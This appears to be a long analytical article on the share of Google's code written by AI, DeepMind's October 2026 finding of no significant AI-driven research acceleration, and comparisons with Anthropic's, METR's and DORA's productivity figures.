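Business Today's *Google engineers turn to Anthropic's Claude Code amid internal challenges* (2026) reported that Google's spokesperson had told Bloomberg there was "tremendous adoption" of internal tools such as Antigravity. That may well be true, but adoption is a poor indicator of preference when most employees cannot choose a competitor's product. The DeepMind teams had a choice, and some of them used Claude Code, which suggests that it was better for at least part of their work.

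### Falling behind in coding

Pichai acknowledged the problem on Alphabet's earnings call on 22 July 2026. He said Google's models were still at the frontier in many respects, but there were areas "we need to improve and coding and agentic coding is an example" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is not losing the AI race*). He also said Google would need Gemini 4 to compete at the next frontier (Southern, 2026, *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier*).

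A DeepMind employee who had worked on model training told Axios that Google had not made agentic coding a priority while it was racing to defend its search business from ChatGPT. Axios interviewed half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees for *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*. Some attributed the low morale to burnout from being a step behind competitors, and others to Google's contract with the Pentagon. Google denied that morale was holding back its models and said fewer AI specialists were leaving than a year earlier.

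*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar explanation from an engineer, who dated the mistake to the summer of 2025. Micah Hill-Smith, head of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's models lagged significantly on tests of coding agents. A Google spokesperson accepted that the company needed to improve in this area. The two employees' accounts are anonymous and could come from the same person, but the benchmark results and Google's admissions support the main point.

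Google was already trying to catch up in April, when it formed a "strike team" under the DeepMind researcher Sebastian Borgeaud to improve its models on long coding tasks, according to Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, was also working on AI coding that month, but he left for Anthropic in June. In August, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman.

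### How a weaker model can write 75% of the code

A company's share of AI-generated code depends on how much its engineers use AI. Most of Google's engineers compare its internal tools with writing the code themselves, so if the tools are faster for routine work, engineers will use them heavily even if Claude would be faster still.

Public benchmarks may also understate how well Google's internal models handle its private codebase, because the models were trained on that code, while the benchmarks test models on unfamiliar projects.

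A weaker model can reach the same AI share as a stronger one with more attempts. Suppose agents write 75 of every 100 changelists, all of the same size. If the stronger model takes two attempts to produce an acceptable changelist and the weaker one takes four, someone or something has to check 150 attempts from the stronger model or 300 from the weaker one. The AI share is 75% in both cases, but the weaker model increases computing costs and the time engineers spend on review, where Google's employees say work has piled up.

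Claude may also have written some of the 75%, since Pichai described it as AI-generated code without limiting it to code from Google's own models.

### Jobs since 2024

Alphabet's workforce has grown while the AI share has risen. The table combines headcounts from Alphabet (2025), dev.ua and Stock Analysis' *Alphabet Inc. (GOOG)* (2026) with the AI share that Google announced nearest to each date:

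| Date | Alphabet employees | AI share announced around then |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 181,269 | more than 25% |
| June 2025 | 187,103 | 30% |
| September 2025 | 190,167 | nearly half |
| December 2025 | 190,820 | about 50% |
| June 2026 | 198,933 | 75% |

Alphabet's workforce grew by almost 10% in 21 months. It added more than 4,000 people in the second quarter of 2026, when the AI-generated share of Google's code reached 75%. But Alphabet did not say which kinds of jobs had grown, as IT之家's *谷歌逆势扩招* (2026) pointed out, so the number of engineers could have risen more slowly than the total, or even fallen.

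Google's executives have consistently said they want more engineers. In June 2025 Pichai called AI "an accelerator" and said he expected the engineering workforce to grow into 2026 "because it allows us to do more", according to People Matters' *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai predicts AI will create jobs*. Ashkenazi said in July 2026 that Alphabet would keep adding people in AI and cloud computing, according to ETtoday's *AI沒想像中萬能！Google等大企業改口* (2026). Google also hired more than 85 specialists in under six months for a new engineering centre in Singapore, according to Cheong's *Google ramps up hiring for its Singapore engineering centre* (2026).

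Google's executives have also tried to limit headcount growth. FXStreet's *Alphabet sees 35% increase in cloud revenue in Q3* (2024) reported that Ashkenazi listed "optimizing our head count growth" among Google's cost measures on the October 2024 call. In February 2026, she presented AI-written code as a way to do more with the "current footprint". This is the closest Google has come to linking the AI share to its workforce. AI may have allowed Google to hire fewer engineers, but hiring slowed before coding agents were in wide use. Alphabet's headcount grew by 22% in 2022, shrank by 4% in 2023 and barely changed in 2024.

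Google has continued to cut jobs. It laid off 12,000 people in 2023 and at least 1,000 in 2024, according to eWeek (2025). It laid off hundreds more in January 2026, including some from engineering teams. TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026) reports that employees petitioned Pichai in July for guaranteed severance pay and for voluntary buyouts before any compulsory layoffs. Their union says Google has offered voluntary exit packages to more than 70,000 people since the campaign began. Google has not confirmed that AI caused any of the cuts.

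The evidence on entry-level jobs comes mostly from outside Google. After reporting the 75% figure, Semafor warned that junior engineers were becoming "an endangered species". It cited Snap, which cut its planned headcount after reaching 65% AI-generated code, and a Stanford analysis showing that employment among younger software developers had fallen 20% since late 2022. Agents can do many of the small, well-defined tasks that teams give to beginners, so Google may well need fewer beginners. However, the head of the human resources company Lattice said many employers were reopening junior posts to recruit people who already knew how to work with AI, according to ETtoday. Google does not publish its headcount by seniority, so outsiders cannot tell which trend it is following.

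## October 2026: Google DeepMind tests whether AI speeds up its research

In October 2026, Google published an assessment of whether AI was speeding up AI development. The assessment is part of the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers Google's new flagship model. Its two main findings were that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that some parts of the work "are getting automated, but humans remain involved".

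"End-to-end" presumably means the whole process, from choosing a research idea to finishing a model. Google discusses the question in its chapter on loss of control. If AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, and people would have less time to find its flaws.

### 75% of the code, 12% of the changelists

AI creates more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Production code usually means code in working products and systems rather than one-off experiments. The newspaper applies the figure to DeepMind, but it could cover the whole company, since Pichai said in April that the share for all of Google's new code was 75%.

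Agents produce a much smaller share by themselves. Google reported that autonomous agents directly made 11.9% of changelists in September, up from 7.5% in April. The News International reported that about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. The 11.9% and 88% add up to about 100%, so they probably come from a single count, in which a changelist counts as an agent's own only if nobody had to keep guiding or editing it.

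The newspaper also reported, in loose wording, that the share of changes with "nearly 75% AI involvement" rose from 44% to 91% over the same months. This probably refers to changes in which AI wrote at least 75% of the code. If so, and if all the agents' own changelists pass that threshold, the lab's changelists divide like this:

| Kind of changelist | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
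| Made directly by an autonomous agent | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| At least 75% AI-written, with a person guiding | 36.5% | 79.1% |
| Less than 75% AI-written | 56% | 9% |

AI therefore wrote most of the typical changelist in September, with a person directing the work. An engineer might ask an agent for a new way of loading training data, reject its first plan, point out a case it missed and rewrite a few lines herself. The agent would have written nearly all the code, but not autonomously.

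AI can write more than 75% of the code while agents make only 12% of the changelists, because the 12% leaves out work that a person guided. For example, if AI writes all of the code in 12 out of 100 equally long changelists, 90% of it in 79 and 20% of it in the last 9, it writes about 85% of the code overall. Since the changelists are the same length, the gap in this example doesn't come from the difference between counting lines and counting changelists.

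The rise from 44% to 91% may exaggerate how much the work changed. A small change in how engineers worked, such as AI's share of a typical changelist growing from 70% to 80%, would move many changelists over the threshold. The growth in autonomous changelists doesn't have this problem, and it was much slower.

Ashkenazi said in February that "coding agents" wrote about half of Google's code. Given these figures, she cannot have meant agents working alone, unless the rest of Google was far ahead of its AI laboratory. For agents to write half the code in 7.5% of the changelists, their changelists would have to be about 12 times as long as the others on average. If engineers' changelists averaged 100 lines, the agents' would average more than 1,200, which is too large under Google's guidance. This suggests that by "agents" she meant AI coding tools in general, or at least agents under close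 supervision.

DeepMind's 11.9% looks low beside figures from GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. Rojas (2026) reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents opened more than 40% of pull requests there in September, up from 17% in March. But GitHub's figure is based on who opened each pull request. It can include one that an agent opened at a developer's request and the developer then corrected several times, which DeepMind would probably class as guided. It may also include many that nobody merged.

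It is hard to predict when agents will do most of the lab's coding unaided. Their share of changelists grew by 4.4 percentage points in five months. It would reach half in about three and a half years if it kept growing by the same number of points each month, or in about 16 months if it kept growing by the same proportion. Two measurements are too few to tell which kind of growth is under way.

### Seventy-four engineering tasks

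Google also tested how its models performed without help on 74 machine-learning engineering tasks. It reported that Argon completed the task in about half of its attempts, compared with 27% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Flash models are Google's smaller, cheaper ones, so part of the difference reflects model size rather than progress over time. Argon was Google's first proprietary model above the Flash class in more than seven months, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, compared with 41 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous larger model. The newer Flash model beat the older large one by 11 points, which suggests that Google's models had also improved a lot for their size.

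Two very different models could both have a success rate of half. One might complete every task half the time, while the other always completes the same 37 tasks and never the rest. With three attempts per task, the first would complete about 88% of the tasks at least once, and the second would still complete half. The first would be much more useful to a laboratory if someone or something could tell which attempts had succeeded.

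Research also involves many steps that depend on one another. If a project has five steps and an agent has a 27% chance of completing each, it gets through all five about once in 700 attempts. At 50% it succeeds about once in 32, so it still fails almost every time. A researcher who checks each step can have the agent repeat only the one that failed, and at 50% the project would then take about ten attempts at single steps. This may be why so much of the lab's code comes from AI under human guidance and so little from agents alone.

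Real research is also less clearly defined and harder to check than most test tasks. Charles Foster of METR called an earlier benchmark "an early warning sign" because its tasks were self-contained and easy to check, leaving a big gap between them and AI research, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. An agent given an engineering task may have to make a training program run or raise a model's score, but a researcher often has to decide which score is worth raising and may not know for months whether she chose well.

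### A straight line through 123 models

Google looked for acceleration in research results using a capability index covering 123 models and 92 benchmarks. The index rose steadily, by about 0.1 points a month. Argon was above the trend line.

A capability index combines the results of many tests into one number for each model. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes one called the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. An index is useful because no single benchmark works for long: early models fail almost all of it, and later ones get almost everything right. One standard method estimates a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, so that the following formula fits the known scores as closely as possible:

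expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests.

For example, if a benchmark has *a* = 1 and a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the model's expected score is 50%. If capability rises by 0.1 points a month, a model released a year later is 1.2 points more capable and scores about 77%. A year after that, the expected score is about 92%. The annual gain in score shrinks from 27 percentage points to 15, although capability rose by the same amount in both years. Google's index may use a different formula or scale, but the same problem applies.

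A straight line is some evidence against a large acceleration, because the line should bend upwards if AI were making research faster and faster. The line also has the advantage of measuring what research achieved instead of how much code it took. Argon's position is the main reason for doubt. If it were 0.3 points above the line, for instance, it would be three months ahead of the trend. That could be the start of a steeper line, a single jump or ordinary variation between models. Later models would make it possible to tell which. If the pace had doubled to 0.2 points a month, a model released six months after Argon would be 0.9 points above the old line, compared with 0.3 points if there had been a single jump.

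Artificial Analysis gives some reason to think that Argon was catching up. Argon scored 53, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Google's larger models had fallen well behind before then. A laboratory can improve unusually fast for a while by solving problems that its competitors have already solved, even if the pace of the field doesn't change.

The index also lags behind changes in how Google works. Argon was already available to selected users on 30 September, so Google must have made most of the important decisions about its design and training months earlier. The share of mostly AI-written changelists didn't reach 91% until September. If this way of working speeds up research, the effect would appear mainly in later models.

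The index shows the combined effect of AI and other influences, so even a straight line would not prove that AI had no effect. Progress may get harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, and AI may be keeping the pace steady. Companies also keep spending more on computing power, which should raise the pace even without AI.

### Why more code need not mean faster research

As with migrations, faster coding shortens only part of the job, and in research much of the rest is waiting for experiments. If a researcher spends two days programming an experiment, five waiting for it to run and three interpreting the result, even instant programming would let her complete only 25% more experiments a year. She can run several at once, but that doesn't help when each one depends on the result of the last.

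Computing power sets another limit. Suppose a team has 1,000 chips and each experiment needs 100 of them for five days. The team can run ten experiments at a time, or 60 in a 30-day month. If its researchers used to program 40 a month and AI lets them program 80, they can still run only 60. Output rises by half instead of doubling, and further gains in programming add nothing until the team gets more chips.

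Coding agents use computing power too. Argon produced an average of 62,000 tokens per task on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. Chips that run agents may not be available for experiments, so a laboratory has to decide which use is worth more.

Choosing which experiments to run may be the hardest part of the research to speed up. If 6 of the team's 60 monthly experiments lead to a better model, a researcher who could raise that number to 12 by picking more promising ones would double the team's progress without writing more code. An agent that makes poor ideas quick to program could even slow the team down by filling the queue with experiments the team would previously have skipped.

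All of these limits can change. In May 2025, Transformer reported, DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that improves algorithms, including ones for training the models it runs on. If an agent like this cut the computing power needed for each experiment by 20%, the team with 1,000 chips could run 75 experiments a month instead of 60. The improvement might take only a few lines of code, so AI's effect on research could be much larger than its share of the code, though it can also be much smaller.

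### Kavukcuoglu on recursive self-improvement

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now leads DeepMind, gave a more optimistic account weeks after the safety report. In an interview published on 29 November, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International. The newspaper explained the term as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve the next systems. It also linked this to faster releases, since Google had launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

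The releases are weak evidence that research had sped up. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that Argon came out after "months of delays and a leadership shakeup". A delay can push several launches into the same few weeks. Models in one family also tend to share much of their research, so four launches in 36 days do not mean Google did four models' worth of work in that time. Alphabet was also planning to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, about $20 billion more than the top of the range it had given in February. More computing power can speed up research with or without AI's help.

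Whether Kavukcuoglu contradicted the October findings depends partly on what he meant by recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says, "We are not there yet." DeepMind had not reached that point either, if people were still repeatedly guiding 88% of its changes. In the looser sense that The News International describes, AI only has to help with the work, and Google's second finding was that it does.

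Some disagreement remains even under the looser definition. If AI was a major factor in the lab's progress, its research should be moving faster than it would without AI, and Google had just reported no significant acceleration. But Kavukcuoglu may have been comparing progress with what it would have been without AI, while Google compared it with the lab's earlier pace. If progress would have slowed from 0.10 to 0.08 points a month without AI because the remaining problems were harder, and AI kept it at 0.10, research would be 25% faster than without AI. Kavukcuoglu could then fairly call AI a major factor, even though the index would still show a straight line.

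The timing may also matter. Google's figures on code ended in September, and Kavukcuoglu spoke two months later, after three more Gemini 4 models came out. A real change in that time is possible, and METR found faster progress at Anthropic when it examined that company in November. But two months is very little time for new research methods to affect finished models.

The company had an interest in how people understood both statements. A chief executive competing for customers and researchers has reason to describe his laboratory's progress as self-reinforcing. After interviewing 25 AI researchers, Field (2026) observed in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that leading AI companies often claim in public to be on track for recursive self-improvement. But in a safety report, a finding of rapid acceleration would raise awkward questions about whether the company should release the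 model.

The October findings are better supported than Kavukcuoglu's reported remarks, because Google gave measurements with the findings and the remarks included none. The findings are good evidence that AI had not transformed the pace of research by the time Google built Argon, but much weaker evidence against a moderate gain, such as the 25% in the example. Most of the lab's shift to AI-written code also came too late for Argon to be a test of its effect.

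## October 2026: Google turns from the percentage to output and rollbacks

In October 2026, Pichai declined to update Google's share of AI-generated code. He was speaking to Alex Kantrowitz on the *Big Technology Podcast*, in an interview released on 20 October, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). Kantrowitz asked for a newer number than the 25% from 2024. *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026) quotes Pichai as calling the percentage "like meaningless" because "every part of code we now touch is influenced by AI deeply".

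Pichai instead reported that in four weeks with Gemini 4 Argon, Google's engineers had submitted 30% more code and rollbacks of submitted changes had fallen by about a third. He took the fall in rollbacks to mean that people were writing code more productively and better. He also said engineers had tried Argon on complex projects, some touching millions of lines.

He was more cautious about recursive self-improvement than Kavukcuoglu would be a month later. According to *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, 龙's summary on a Chinese financial news site, he said Google was still far from the end state, and that agents were helping researchers build models, not replacing the researchers.

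### What rose by 30%

The reports disagree about what the 30% measures. 每经网's *谷歌CEO：公司正牺牲云业务短期收入支持前沿AI研发，2027年算力难以锁定* (2026) uses a Chinese phrase for the volume of code submitted, which could mean the number of submissions or the amount of code in them. 龙 calls it "code sales", which makes no sense for software that Google writes for itself. Dominguez, who watched the whole interview, mentions the rollbacks but not the 30%.

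The word "sales" in the translation may be a transcription error for "CLs", which sounds very similar and is what Google's engineers call changelists. If so, Pichai was talking about the number of changelists, not the number of lines. This is a guess, but it would explain the odd translation.

Google announced Argon on 30 September and made it available to everyone on 13 October, a week before the interview came out. The four weeks of data must therefore have begun by 22 September, so Google's engineers had the model before the public did.

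They were also replacing weaker tools. After Google's developer conference in May, Pichai had said the company was "a bit behind at this moment" in agentic coding and long tasks, according to Search Engine Journal's *Pichai Says Google Is ‘A Bit Behind’ On Agentic Coding*. Gains from catching up may not recur with the next model.

### Why the share tells less near 100%

Pichai's objection to the percentage is partly about attribution. Code "influenced" by AI is a much broader category than code "generated" by it. If an engineer asks an agent to explain a function and then writes the repair herself, AI has influenced the code without writing any of it. Once engineers work this way on everything, the share of AI-influenced code reaches 100% and stays there, however much the tools improve.

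The share of code that AI generates can't exceed 100% either, so as it gets close, even large increases in output barely change it. If people keep writing 100 lines a week, total weekly output is 400 lines when the AI share is 75%, 1,000 lines at 90% and 10,000 lines at 99%.

A better model also has little room to raise the percentage when it is already high. If Argon replaces 90 lines of clumsy AI code with 90 lines of good AI code, the percentage stays the same.

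Calling the percentage "meaningless" still goes too far. Autonomous agents made only 11.9% of Google DeepMind's changelists in September, so a share that counted only their work could rise for years before reaching a ceiling. Knowing what kind of code people still write by hand would also be useful, since AI probably does worst there. Google had publicised the 75% figure only six months earlier, when probably few people at the company thought that AI had no influence on the rest.

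### More changelists without more software

The number of changelists rises when engineers finish more work, but also when they divide the same work into smaller pieces. For example, 100 changelists of 130 lines and 130 changelists of 100 lines both add 13,000 lines, but the second count is 30% higher. Agents that follow Google's guidance on small changes would therefore raise the count even if they wrote no more code, though their changes would be easier to review.

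If Pichai meant the amount of code, splitting doesn't affect the figure, but agents can pad it by writing long tests, repeating existing code or solving simple problems in complicated ways.

Bug fixes count toward both measures. An agent that introduces a bug and then fixes it has made two submissions, one more than an engineer who got the code right the first time.

The size of the increase suggests that some of it came from changes of this sort. By the formula for the effect of faster coding, an engineer who codes for a third of her week would have to cut her coding time by 69% to get 30% more done, and do so within four weeks, on top of whatever earlier tools already saved her. The formula is too strict for agents, which can work while she is in a meeting or asleep, so a real gain of 30% is possible. But a single change of model would then have produced three times the 10% rise in engineering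 velocity that Google estimated in 2025.

The baseline could also matter, and Pichai doesn't seem to have given one. If Google compared the four weeks with the previous four, the earlier period included late August, when many people are on holiday. If 10% of engineers were away in the first period and 4% in the second, submissions would rise by almost 7% without anyone working faster.

The number of submissions is also a poor measure of what the code is worth. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an 11-hour run in which Argon looked for ways to speed up one of Google's open-source tools for building agents. The tool has about 205,000 lines of code in nearly 800 files, and the causes of a slowdown are often far from where the slowdown appears. Google adopted two of the resulting optimisations. Together they cut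 the time to prepare a long session by about 40% and made the package load 21% faster from a cold start.

Reviewers rejected four other optimisations from the same run. They had to read and understand all six, but neither of Pichai's measures would include the time spent on the four rejected ones, because both count only submitted code. If agents produce three proposals for every one that Google accepts, submissions and rollbacks could both look good while reviewers fall further behind. Google's employees were already complaining about that in May.

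### A third fewer rollbacks

Pichai reported that submissions rose while rollbacks fell. If engineers were simply approving more bad code, both should have risen, so the two numbers together are better evidence than either alone.

But a third fewer rollbacks could refer to the rate or the count. The two Chinese reports say the rollback rate fell, while Dominguez writes of a decrease in rollbacks. If Google had 100 submissions and 6 rollbacks before Argon, and submissions then rose by 30%, the results would be:

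| | Before | After, if the rate fell by a third | After, if the count fell by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 100 | 130 | 130 |
| Rollbacks | 6 | about 5 | 4 |
| Rollback rate | 6% | 4% | 3.1% |
| Submissions that stayed in | 94 | about 125 | 126 |

The number of submissions that stay in the codebase is almost the same either way. The difference matters more for quality, because if the number of rollbacks fell by a third, the rollback rate fell by nearly half.

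Smaller changelists could produce much of the fall in the rollback rate. If engineers divide the same code, with the same six faults, into 130 changelists instead of 100, the rate drops from 6% to 4.6%, a fall of 23%, even though the code has not improved. The rest of the fall, from 4.6% to 4%, would need another explanation, such as better code or better checks before submission.

Engineers can also avoid a rollback by fixing the fault in a new changelist, which becomes more attractive when an agent can write the fix in a few minutes. If they repair two of the six faulty changes this way, rollbacks fall by a third, from six to four, and submissions rise by two. Both measures improve even though the original code was no better.

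Four weeks is also a short time to judge a change. If half of all rollbacks happened on the first day and the rest were spread evenly over the next four weeks, only about three-quarters of the eventual rollbacks of a four-week period's changes would have happened by the end of that period, because the latest changes would have had little time to fail. If Google compared that with an older period whose rollbacks were complete, it would see a fall of a quarter even if quality had stayed the same. The actual distortion is probably smaller, because Google's central tests find many breakages within hours.

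Some damage never leads to a rollback. A function that duplicates an existing one passes its tests, and so does code that nobody on the team fully understands. The duplicate causes a problem a year later, when an engineer changes one copy and misses the other. A security flaw can also go unnoticed until so much else depends on the code that engineers usually have to repair it rather than roll it back.

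Argon probably did help. In Google's own tests, it did much better than Gemini 3.7 Flash on engineering tasks. But on 1 October, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) covered a report that it might do worse in real use than its benchmark scores suggested. The submission and rollback figures are evidence against that because they come from real work, but they are much weaker evidence that Google's engineers were getting 30% more done.

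### METR's trial of 2025

Outside Google, the best-known experiment on AI and coding speed found that AI slowed developers down. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the Cursor editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

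Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of the time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

Because the same developers worked both with and without AI, the result can't be due to faster people choosing AI, as it could be in an observational study. But the study had only 16 developers, and they were unusually hard to help because they knew their projects so well that they could often write a change faster than they could explain it to a model. Their projects also had demanding standards for style and documentation that early-2025 models often failed to meet. In Google's 2024 trial, by contrast, engineers worked on code that was new to them, and the trial found that they took roughly a fifth less time with AI.

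The 19% figure is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, which can run tests, correct their own mistakes and work for hours. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened is more likely to carry over to them, because it depends on people's judgement, not on a particular model. That gap is a good reason to prefer submissions and rollbacks, despite their flaws, to surveys that ask engineers how much time they save.

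### Why the 2026 follow-up came out inconclusive

In August 2025 METR started a larger study, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI now cut task time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

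METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others.

Leaving tasks out of a study can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand, and AI saves 5% on six of them and 60% on the other four. Her average saving is 27%. If she keeps those four out of the study because she is unwilling to do them without AI, the researchers measure a saving of only 5%.

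Tasks were also hard to time, because a developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while it runs doesn't spend a clear number of minutes on either. This problem gets worse as agents improve, and it is one reason to count finished changes over a month, as Google does, instead of timing individual tasks.

The follow-up is therefore reasonable evidence that the slowdown of early 2025 had gone by the end of that year, at least for the returning developers. It can't provide an estimate for Argon, because the developers used older models and the tasks best suited to agents were the most likely to be missing.

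### DORA on throughput and stability

Google's DORA programme has long looked at output and faults together, much as Pichai did. Its throughput measures include how often a team releases software and how long a change takes to reach users. Its instability measures include the share of releases that need an immediate fix or rollback, and the amount of unplanned work caused by faults that users run into.

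In its 2024 report, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability. Its 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, drew on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, 90% of whom used AI at work. It found that teams that used more AI now had higher throughput but still had more instability.

Pichai reported the first half of that pattern without the second. Better tools could be one reason. DORA surveyed its respondents in mid-2025, before most of them could have used agents like Argon. But Faros AI's data from May 2026 still showed incidents per pull request rising, so better tools had not solved the problem everywhere by then.

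Google may be better prepared than most companies. DORA describes AI as an "amplifier" that makes strong organisations stronger and weak ones worse. Google tests its code extensively, so it should catch more of an agent's mistakes than a company with few tests. If that is the explanation, other companies shouldn't expect the same result from the same model.

DORA's instability measure and Google's rollback figure also count faults at different points. A changelist can pass Google's tests, stay in the codebase and cause trouble weeks later, when the product reaches users. DORA would count that as instability, but Google's figure might not include it.

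DORA's evidence relies on what people say about their teams, and the developers in METR's study were wrong even about their own speed. The evidence is also correlational, so teams under pressure to release quickly may adopt more AI and also break more things, without one causing the other.

Google could settle much of this by giving its next model to a random half of its teams a month before the rest, then comparing lines, changelists, review hours, rollbacks and later bug fixes in the two groups. The holiday season would affect both halves equally, and a few more months of records would show most of the delayed faults. With tens of thousands of engineers now using agents, Google could measure even a small effect precisely.

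## How Google's figure compares with those of other companies

Anthropic offers the closest comparison with Google's 75%. In May 2026, a month after Pichai's announcement, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase.

The other companies' figures are harder to compare with Google's. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella gave estimates in conversation, and Meta's figure is a target.

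| Company | Date | Speaker or document | Quantity | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | April 2026 | Pichai | 75% of new code | Probably measured, method unpublished |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | *When AI builds itself* | over 80% of lines merged to production | Measurement |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Securities filing | over 90% of code contributions | Probably measured, unit undefined |
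| OpenAI | April 2026 | Brockman | 80% of "your code" | Estimate |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | Nadella | 20–30% of code in its repositories | Estimate |
| Meta | Goal for 2026 | Internal target | 65% of engineers using AI for over 75% of their code | Target |

### Anthropic's 80% and 90%

The 80% is the best defined of these figures. Anthropic counts lines merged to production and credits Claude with those it can trace to the model in its records. Gaps in those records lower the share. The total also includes files generated by conventional software, which Anthropic doesn't credit to Claude. If Claude writes 800 of 1,000 lines, engineers write 100 and conventional software generates 100, the AI share is 80%, even though Claude wrote 89% of the lines that conventional software didn't generate.

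Anthropic's staff have given higher numbers in public. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads work on the coding agent Claude Code, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). He said Claude wrote all 49 pull requests he had submitted in two days. Four months later the measured share was just over 80%. Part of the difference may come from scripts and experimental code, which the company's leaders include in their estimates but the measurement excludes.

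Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, Anthropic's share was in the low single digits, while Google's was already above 25%. Even so, Anthropic's engineers probably weren't using AI much less than Google's. Many people then copied code from a chatbot into their editor, and that code may well be missing from Anthropic's records, whereas Google's completion tool could log every accepted suggestion.

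Anthropic reported the figure of over 90% for September in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. In *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, Montoro (2026) pointed out that the company did not specify what counts as a contribution. Some of the rise since May could therefore come from counting a wider range of code.

### Forty-five times as much code per engineer

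Anthropic also disclosed that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as the average for 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In the second quarter, the company had put the increase at 8 times. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, put it at 2.5 times for the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times for the first quarter of 2026. A jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter would break sharply from that trend. Engineers may have started running far more agents, but Anthropic probably also counted code differently for the two figures.

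Code per engineer measures total output, which an AI share does not. Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all by hand, and now produces 45 times as much, or 4,500 lines. If AI writes 90% of them, the remaining 450 are still more than four times her 2024 output. She is very unlikely to be typing that much, so either most of those 450 lines are machine-generated or misattributed, or the AI share is well above 90%. The share would have to be about 98% for her to write no more by hand than she did in 2024.

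Writing more code doesn't mean that a researcher gets 45 times as much done. If she spent half her time coding and every project needed a fixed amount of code, instant coding would at most double both her output and the amount of code she wrote. Anthropic's engineers were already writing eight times as much code by spring 2026, so they must have been writing more code for each project.

Kwa tried to work out what the eightfold increase was worth. He used a standard economic formula in which output depends on both code and other work:

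gain in a researcher's output = *M*^*β*

Here *M* is the factor by which the amount of code increased, and *β* is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, the gain is about 2.8 times. The estimate barely changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work.

The eightfold increase overstates the gain if AI uses more lines to do the same work. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI allowed wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa's rough midpoint is 1.8, which would reduce the eightfold increase to about 4.4 times. People also use agents to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a chart of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Allowing for these problems, Kwa estimated a gain of about 2.5 times, and noted that others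 at METR disagreed.

The pace of AI progress should increase by less than that, because it also depends on computing power. Anthropic's figures for early 2026 therefore shrink as they get closer to research results:

| What is measured | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times | Count of lines |
| Output with AI, compared with no AI | 4 times | Median estimate of 130 research staff |
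| A researcher's output | about 2.5 times | Kwa's model |
| Overall pace of AI progress | "well short of" 2 times | Anthropic's own judgement |

### Work led by Claude, and METR's assessment

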